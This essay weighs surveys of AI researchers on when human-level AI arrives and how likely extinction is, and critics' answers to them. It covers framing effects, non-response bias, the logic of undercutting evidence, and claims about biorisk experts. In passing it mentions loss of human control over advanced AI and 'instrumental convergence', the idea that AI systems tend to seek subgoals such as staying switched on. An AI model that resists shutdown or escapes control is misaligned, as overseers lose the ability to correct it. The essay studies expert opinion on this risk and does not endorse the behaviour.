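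The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wording can't explain the larger shift, because the question stayed the same. The wider sampling frame in 2023 could have, but respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 48 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. When asked in 2024 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent chose slower, and 29 percent chose the current speed.

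### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 2047 date comes from a question about tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports answers to a question about occupations, namely when machines would outperform human workers in every occupation at lower cost. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

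In 2023, AI researchers forecast that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, 69 years later. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines should beat humans at every occupation no later than they do at every task. The gap had been 104 years in 2022, and it was still 56 years in December 2024, when the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of the obstacles. Some may have pictured physical work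 only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The gap matters for Ord's estimate of a one in two chance of human-level AI within a century. In the 2016 survey, the question about tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2061, which implies more than 50 percent by 2120, a century after his book came out. The question about occupations gave a 50 percent chance by 2138, which implies less than 50 percent by 2120. Ord's estimate lies between the two results. He gives the later date in an endnote, where he says the survey's estimate may be unstable because of this gap.

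Even the same question about tasks produces different dates when it is asked in different formats. AI Impacts gave half the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. It gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely the milestone was within each. The team then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The 50 percent date is the year the average curve reaches 50 percent.

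Respondents who started from probabilities put that date 17 years away, in 2040, while those who started from years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both formats equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is more accurate. A team that had used only one format would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later, even though the researchers' beliefs were the same.

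The surveys are reliable evidence that AI researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years that the combined formats gave in 2022. The surveys are much less reliable about the date itself, so a forecast of 2047 should probably be read as a rough estimate in decades, not as a specific year.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

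For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts used three versions of the question about extinction and randomly assigned one to each respondent. It also asked everyone about the long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task, and respondents divided 100 percent probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
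| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the researchers who read the version about loss of control gave higher probabilities. With groups this large, a 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 edition showed a gap in the same direction. This looks like the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in their own survey.

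The mean answer to the fourth question was much lower, although respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. People probably give more weight to good outcomes when they have to divide 100 percent among good and bad ones than when they answer a single question about extinction.

The medians make some differences look larger than they are. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10 percent. For the version about loss of control, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. That share was lower for the other two versions, with the lowest at 41 percent. A difference of ten points or less in the share was therefore enough to double the median.

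The same thing happened between the last two editions, when the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024 while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. According to Portfolio, 51 percent of respondents across the three versions now give at least 10 percent, so the median has only just reached that level. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, though by less than the doubled median implies.

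All four figures cover more than extinction. The first three include permanent disempowerment, and the fourth includes anything a respondent considers extremely bad, so they are closer to estimates of existential risk. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents meant for literal extinction, but it thinks the share may be low because some of them wrote about other disasters in their comments.

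Wording also affects how much support researchers seem to give to work on these dangers. The 70 percent who wanted more priority for AI safety research had read a broad definition, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying existential risk. The survey also summarized Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the researchers who read this summary, 54 percent called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Supporters of the existential risk agenda could quote the 70 percent figure, and opponents could quote this last result.

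Some changes of wording make little difference. AI Impacts gave some respondents a definition of safety research that also mentioned bias in AI models, which might have attracted people who care more about discrimination than about extinction. The two groups' answers were almost identical.

### Answers nearly a million times lower

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger framing effect when it asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI. According to Grace and colleagues, two ways of asking led to answers that differed by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

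According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the group with the low estimates first read examples of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. They then answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

The experiment therefore changed two things at once, and we can't tell from the result alone how much each contributed. Someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" may take it as a typical size for a small risk. But asking for percentages also influences the answers, because people tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. The low answers may be no closer to people's real beliefs than the high ones. Many of the graduates may have had no particular probability in mind until they were asked.

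AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it is very unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. This is a good answer to the claim that people merely rounded up, but it doesn't help much if they had no stable belief to round.

AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who have not. If more thought led people to the tiny probabilities, the first group's estimates should be lower. But people may think more about AI risk because they already find it plausible, and that possibility weakens the comparison.

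The effect may be smaller among AI researchers, who are used to working with numbers, though Grace and colleagues accept that it could apply to them to some degree. They could easily test this by giving a random tenth of the next edition's respondents the "1 in X" format, half of them with the lightning example and half without. Until someone does this, the 5 percent is best read as the answer researchers give when asked for a percentage. Even an effect much smaller than the one among the graduates would invalidate a cost-effectiveness calculation based on the 5 percent.

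### Would the other 85 percent have answered differently?

AI Impacts took several steps to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting who took part. It wrote to every author whose address it could find, rather than letting people pass the survey on to friends. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also offered payment, which gives researchers who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. In a pilot, it offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. Many more people answered in the paid group, so the team offered everyone the money, or a donation to charity where it couldn't pay them.

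AI Impacts showed the version of the question that asked about extinction within 100 years to only about a quarter of respondents, chosen at random, so that it could ask more questions without a longer survey. Some critics have wrongly concluded from the 655 answers that the other 2,000 people skipped it. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if the people who didn't answer had all been the least worried, the median answer to both sets of questions about extreme outcomes would still have been 5 percent.

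Random assignment doesn't correct for differences between people who took the survey and those who never started it. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents to check for such differences. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to answer, and they gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate makes the survey slightly understate researchers' concern.

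Margaret Mitchell said in Scientific American that she had ignored her own invitation, and she guessed that senior people with crowded inboxes would do the same. A 2019 survey by other researchers, which used much the same sampling frame as the first AI Impacts survey, supports her guess about who replies. It got answers from 524 of 3,030 researchers, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the forecasting part, found that respondents had a lower h-index than non-respondents (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work at universities.

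It is harder to say whether senior people in industry would give different estimates of the danger. In the 2023 survey, the median was at least 5 percent among both industry and university respondents. AI Impacts thinks the latest edition of its survey has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of such companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, approached people through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so we can't tell from the interviews which way the missing employees would move the median.

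An influx of people who work on AI safety did not produce AI Impacts' result. Its best evidence for this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. Only about 10 percent of respondents said the topic was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have worked on AI safety.

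A subtler kind of non-response bias is still possible. Among researchers who rarely think about AI risk, those who consider all long-range speculation silly may have been less willing to take a 15-minute survey about the future of AI. The respondents with little interest in risk would then not represent all such researchers either. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined, and two of the 12 who answered objected to the possible effects of such research. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to support an estimate.

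Self-selection was much stronger at a public event at Harvard University, where audience members answered a question adapted from the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event fell in the range from 40 to 60 percent. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap between this answer and the survey's, because the question was slightly different, the answers were in ranges, and more than two years had passed. But an audience that chose to come is a poor guide to anyone else's opinion, and AI Impacts was right not to let its survey spread by word of mouth.

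### The argument over a 15 percent response rate

AI Impacts defends its response rate as normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many medical journals want response rates above 60 percent, and that bias is more likely on a subject as divisive as AI risk. The critic is right that a normal response rate can still be a bad one. If most large expert surveys have this problem, that is a reason to be careful with all of them.

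About 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how much non-response could have inflated that share. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. The true share would then be about 20 percent, which is half the reported figure but still one researcher in five.

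Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates implausible, because the invitation didn't mention risk and the largest differences between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were around 1.5 times. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, correcting for that would reduce the 40 percent to 31 percent. His guess is reasonable, but response rates by age or employer are only an indirect guide to response rates by opinion, and nobody has measured the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

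The critic and AI Impacts nearly agree on how to test whether non-response skews the results. The critic proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more. AI Impacts says it could pay some respondents much more than $50 and see how the answers change, although Grace reported that an earlier trial with $100 had not raised the response rate. Telephone calls or a one-question survey might work better than money. If a random sample of a few hundred reached a response rate of 70 percent and still had a median near 5 or 10 percent, the objection about non-response would be much weaker.

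### The critics in Scientific American

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

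The assumption he objects to appears in the question about long-run effects. The three versions of the extinction question don't include it, and their means were higher, so the assumption isn't what makes researchers look worried. His broader complaint about perspective is better supported, since the version that describes a loss of control raised the estimates.

Dietterich is also an example of non-response bias, because he declined to take part because of his opinions. AI Impacts says that about 15 percent of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that they can see only three pages before they have to answer. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the share giving at least 5 percent would only fall from 58 to 49 percent. So people like him who read the questions first can't have distorted the result by much.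 This calculation leaves out people who guessed the contents and never opened the survey, and nobody knows how many there are.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the machines could do or when they would exist. He also thought such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent harms.

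Grace answered that it is worth having at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. That justifies asking the question but not wording it vaguely, and AI Impacts itself lists uncertainty about what respondents have in mind among the survey's main weaknesses. More detail would not necessarily have made the answers less alarming, though, since the version of the question that named a mechanism produced the highest estimates.

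Van Erven's worry about distraction applies more to the news coverage than to the survey, which journalists could also have used to write about present harms. AI Impacts also asked about 11 dangers, some more ordinary than others, and half the respondents reached those questions before reading anything about extinction. In 2023, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024 the figure was 83 percent, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

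Several critics point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She adds that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Outsiders can't check her motives, but they can read the full list of questions, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance. Critics who suspect slanted wording can test their own version on a similar sample.

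Mitchell's complaint that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics still stands. The NeurIPS and ICML authors agreed with the other respondents, but none of the six venues specialises in ethics, so this agreement doesn't show how researchers at ethics conferences would have answered. AI Impacts could invite authors from those conferences next time and report their answers separately. For now, the results describe people who publish at six technical venues, a large part of the field but not all of it.

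Dietterich's most serious objection is that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis. Nobody asks them to defend their numbers. AI Impacts doesn't really dispute this. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they often warrant more careful analysis rather than action on the exact figures. It argues that governments must act on guesses anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. That is a fair reason to consult the survey, but it does little to justify putting 5 percent into a formula.

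### "Half of AI researchers"

In an online discussion of the 2022 edition, a writer stated that 48 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A commenter objected that the figure covered only those who answered, and the writer agreed and changed the sentence. The question had 559 answers, so the 48 percent were about 270 of the more than 4,000 people AI Impacts had invited.

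News headlines often go further. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared opinion and left out disempowerment. The article's first sentence added that AI would "become uncontrollable", but the median for the version of the question about loss of control was 10 percent. Portfolio cautions in its article on the latest edition that the sample doesn't represent all AI experts, but its summary of the article says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance.

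AI Impacts also says it runs its survey to establish, like Ord in his reply to Etzioni, whether people who work on AI worry about existential risk at all. That requires a much weaker result than these headlines claim. In December 2024, about 760 researchers with recent papers at leading venues gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, which is enough to show that some do worry, whatever the people who didn't reply believe.

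## Must critics of expert polls offer evidence of their own?

Dietterich refused to take the AI Impacts survey and van Erven regretted taking it, but neither ran a better one. Whether they should have depends on what they were claiming, because someone who says a poll proves nothing needs different evidence from someone who says the experts believe the opposite.

The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction for all kinds of evidence. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) uses the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. An observer who learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses that reason, because a white object would look red too. Pollock calls the lamp an undercutting defeater, because it stops the evidence from supporting the conclusion without showing that the object is some other colour. A rebutting defeater is a reason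 to think the conclusion is false, such as seeing that the object looks white in daylight.

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, applies the idea to an opinion poll. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87 percent say Republican. Then he finds out that they all chose their answers by tossing a coin. (Coin tosses are extremely unlikely to produce that result, but the logic holds.) The poll is now worthless, but the pollster has learned nothing about how Texans will vote. To rebut the 87 percent figure, he would need evidence such as a sound poll that found 45 percent.

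### Which criticisms need a rival poll?

The 2008 conference survey is easy to undercut. Suppose someone cites it to show that experts on global risks put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent. A critic can reply that Sandberg and Bostrom asked only people at a conference on the subject and don't report how many answered. Pollock himself gives non-random sampling as an example of an undercutting defeater. The critic doesn't have to poll experts who weren't there, but without evidence of their views he can't say whether their estimates would be higher or lower.

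Etzioni, by contrast, claimed that people who work on AI don't share the worry about existential danger, and he needed evidence for that. Showing that the machine learning survey was worthless would have removed Ord's evidence that many researchers worry, but it wouldn't have shown that they don't. Thorstad likewise needs evidence when he makes claims about what most biosecurity experts believe.

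A critic who questions a poll's reliability without arguing that its conclusion is false still needs evidence that the fault is real. The pollster needs some reason to think that the Texans tossed coins, because anyone can imagine a fault in any poll. Critics of the AI Impacts survey can point to its low response rate and to Dietterich's refusal, but they haven't shown that nonrespondents are less worried as a group. Their objection therefore weakens the survey's evidence without eliminating it.

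Bayes' theorem shows how much a partial success of this kind should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 percent estimate of some danger, and a poll result would be five times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. The reader should move to about 5 percent. If a critic shows that the poll's faults reduce that ratio from 5 to 2, the right estimate is about 2 percent. If the poll is worthless, the ratio is 1 and the reader should return to 1 percent. To lower the estimate further, the critic needs a reason to think the danger isn't real.

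### The case against probabilities of AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most thorough undercutting argument in this dispute. They mostly leave aside whether surveys report experts' beliefs correctly. They argue that even a perfect record of those beliefs would be no basis for policy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and nobody can justify these probabilities.

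Insurers justify their risk estimates with past cases. The choice of data might change the estimate for a driver by 20 percent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

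Astronomers can justify an estimate of the risk from asteroids with a physical model. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress in AI or of how governments will respond to it.

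That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

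They also argue that we can't tell from a good track record whom to believe. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. If e is the 1 percent floor, the average gap between their scores under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, is of the order of e² per question, which is tiny compared with luck. Telling them apart therefore takes about 1/e⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/e⁶, or a trillion.

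These figures overstate the difficulty because they are calculated for two forecasters who answer different questions and whose luck is independent. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. But the tournament had only 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, and skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI, so the practical conclusion still holds.

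Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the estimates are probably too high. They say that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and may also expect the change to be dangerous. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that a career in AI leads researchers to underestimate the danger, and it isn't obvious which bias is larger.

They also suspect the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. This isn't much of a distortion, since 0.5 percent is also the right number for calculating expected losses.

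### Can a government decide without an estimate?

AI Impacts defends its survey by replying that governments have to act on guesses anyway, and that reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers them directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people understand words like "negligible" very differently, and that numbers help them find out why they disagree. In her example, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 percent. The sceptic sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80 percent chance. When the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of existential risk rises to one in a thousand, while the worried person's rises only to 10.2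 percent.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it, gives an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times his original estimate of one in a million. This error supports Hickman's argument better than the example itself does, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely".

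Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should act. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean, and a reader of their essay asks whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Their advice works well for policies with other benefits, but badly for a measure whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. Protecting power stations against hackers, for example, is worthwhile whether or not the hackers use AI. But suppose a measure costs $1 billion and its only effect is to halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.02 percent, so a government doesn't have to know whether the chance is 0.4 or 3 percent. If the measure costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 2 percent, and the decision depends on which forecasters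 are right. A rule that every policy must be helpful even if the risk is negligible would reject the measure at either price, which in effect treats the risk as zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry by arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Pollock separates what to believe from what to do. If a doctor has equally good evidence for two diseases, she should believe neither diagnosis. If both diseases are mild and the wrong treatment is dangerous, she should leave the patient alone, but if both are deadly without treatment, she has to pick one to treat. Similarly, a government that can't estimate a risk has no more reason to assume that waiting is safe than to assume that acting is safe.

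Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims do need positive evidence. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and leave the argument for a later essay. The claim is consistent with the rest of their essay, since one can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But distrust of forecasts can't support it. They also say that anyone who trusts the tournament's numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The case for that advice has since weakened, because the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on questions in their own fields that resolved by mid-2025.

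### A survey without forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) did collect their own data. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. Sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step removed. The UCL team thinks asking for a single probability hides that uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk. The objection is partly fair, because a respondent who answers 5 percent can't say how unsure they are of that number. But AI Impacts does publish the whole spread of answers and asks about 11 dangers.

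The UCL team took its sample from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers. It collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and found 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries. Of these respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

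Among researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public in a British government survey. But when they picked harms from a list, researchers and the British public had the same top three: false information, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Fifty-one percent of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is a forecast without a date or a definition.

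A team member sorted 3,718 answers to the open question about respondents' greatest worry by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4 percent, but "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were counted separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, they add up to 8.4 percent, which would rank fourth. Merging related categories would raise other worries too, though. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about how people use AI would still be far ahead.

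O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their data give this little support. A wide range of worries shows that researchers differ from each other, but each could still be sure of their own view. When asked what data a company should be allowed to train on, 25 percent of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers.

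### AI Impacts' criticisms of the UCL survey

AI Impacts grants that the UCL survey is 53 percent larger than its own 2023 survey but calls UCL's methods worse in most respects. It compares UCL's response rate of 4 percent with its own 15 percent and objects that UCL excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. It also says that UCL chose the survey population itself and was not open about how it did so.

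Comparing 4 percent with 15 percent is unfair, because the 4 percent includes only the responses that UCL analysed, while the 15 percent includes everyone who answered anything. UCL reports a rate of 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started. Counting only those who reached the end, the rates are 5.3 percent for UCL and 14 percent for AI Impacts. AI Impacts also leaves out addresses that didn't work, and the UCL paper doesn't mention doing so, which could make UCL's rate look a little lower than it was. The AI Impacts response rate was still about twice UCL's or higher, probably in part because AI Impacts paid people.

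UCL kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which seems to explain the missing fifth of responses. It is odd, though, that so many people would finish a survey without agreeing to take part. AI Impacts later removed 23 percent of the responses to its 2024 edition because it had invited those people by mistake. Both exclusions have a sensible reason, and neither shows that the remaining answers are biased.

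The complaint about openness concerned an earlier report on the UCL survey. The March 2026 paper names the archive, the categories and the dates, so other researchers could draw a similar sample. O'Donovan and colleagues don't argue with AI Impacts point by point, but they call its response "interesting" in a footnote and refer readers to it. They say their response rate is in line with the 8 percent of another survey of AI scientists, and they accept that people who chose to answer may not be typical. So AI Impacts is still right on its best point, that UCL reports no comparison between the people who answered and those who didn't.

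### Do the two surveys contradict each other?

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a popular summary of a UCL survey, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These results can both be true, because UCL asked researchers for their greatest worry and AI Impacts asked them for a probability. A heavy smoker may accept that he has a 10 percent chance of lung cancer and still worry most about his rent.

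The polls' answers are more similar when their questions are more similar. In the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' poll, far more respondents expressed serious concern about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

The two surveys remain in some tension. In AI Impacts' survey, 41 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of something like extinction, while in the UCL survey only 3.4 percent name existential risk as their greatest worry. If the two samples are alike, at most one in twelve of the first group named it, or about one in five if answers about alignment and disempowerment are included. It is strange to believe in a 10 percent chance of the end of humanity and worry more about fake news. People may simply worry most about what is near, or about what they can influence. Or respondents may have given the 10 percent figure only because the form required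 a number, and it may have little to do with how they usually think. If so, the UCL survey undercuts AI Impacts' figures. Researchers could find out by asking the same people both questions.

The UCL team can't use its result to show that the danger is small. If AI researchers' probability estimates reflect no special insight into the future, neither do their rankings of what worries them. Karanam agrees that the value of the answers doesn't lie in their predictive power. The survey can still correct journalists who write as if most AI researchers thought about little besides extinction.

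### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to look for the causes of disagreement. He asked them to rate how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, but not to estimate P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so supporters and critics of AI safety research could each cite a figure from the same survey to support their view.

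One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is central to the argument that Ord gives for the danger. Some 63 percent of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract claims that just 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

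People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But a correlation of 0.30 means that familiarity accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in answers. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. Much of the correlation may come from this group, since they know the terms and are worried about the risks.

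Worried people also have more reason to learn the terms. Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

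Field's result undercuts polls of AI researchers in general, whether they report high or low risk. If most respondents hardly know a central argument for the danger, their median of 5 percent isn't an informed estimate, and a median of zero wouldn't be one either. But Field's sample is too small and too dependent on his contacts to describe the profession.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 edition | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
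|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI venues | Random authors of AI papers on arXiv | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus PhD students, contacts and AI safety fellows |
| Number emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 | 1,090 |
| Started or answered something | 15% | 7.6% | About 10% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% | About 8% reached the last third |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 | 111 |
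| Payment | $50 | None | None mentioned |
| Comparison with people who didn't answer | Yes, by background | None reported | None reported |
| What respondents gave | A probability of extinction or similar | Their one greatest worry | Familiarity with terms and agreement with statements |
| Main result on extreme risks | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 3.4% name existential risk | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
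| What the answers can't show | Whether the probability is right | How likely researchers think extinction is | Whether learning the arguments changes minds |

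## Do most experts reject high estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics?

David Thorstad says that most experts reject high estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics. In parts 9 to 13 of his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", he argues against estimates that put the existential risk from such pandemics between 1.0 and 3.3 percent by 2100. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is at the top of that range. A reader who criticised Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he had handled one of the historical cases in *The Precipice* well, but that reader and at least one other objected to what he says about experts.

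Thorstad writes of the experts that "the rest of us could do worse than to follow their example". In other words, people without training in biology should keep their estimates low because specialists do. This advice is good only if most specialists have low estimates and are likely to be right. Forum readers asked how he knew what most specialists think.

### What exactly does Thorstad say about experts?

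In part 10, Thorstad writes that "experts widely believe that existential biorisk in this century is quite low", where biorisk means the risk from diseases, natural or engineered. In part 11, he calls experts "largely unconvinced that there is a serious risk of large-scale biological attacks", particularly attacks that could lead to existential catastrophe. In part 13, which is about Ord, he says he has already shown that "most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim".

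These statements need different evidence. Someone can be unconvinced of a danger because they have never looked into it, or because they have looked and found the arguments weak. The forum's topic page *biorisk skepticism* defines the term as scepticism about arguments that biological agents pose a catastrophic or existential risk, and a person can doubt those arguments without estimating the risk. The statement in part 13 is the hardest to support, because it requires more than half of experts to reject Ord's figure, and by a wide margin. The statement in part 10 is so vague that Ord might agree with it. As one forum reader pointed out, 3.3 percent could itself count as "quite low".

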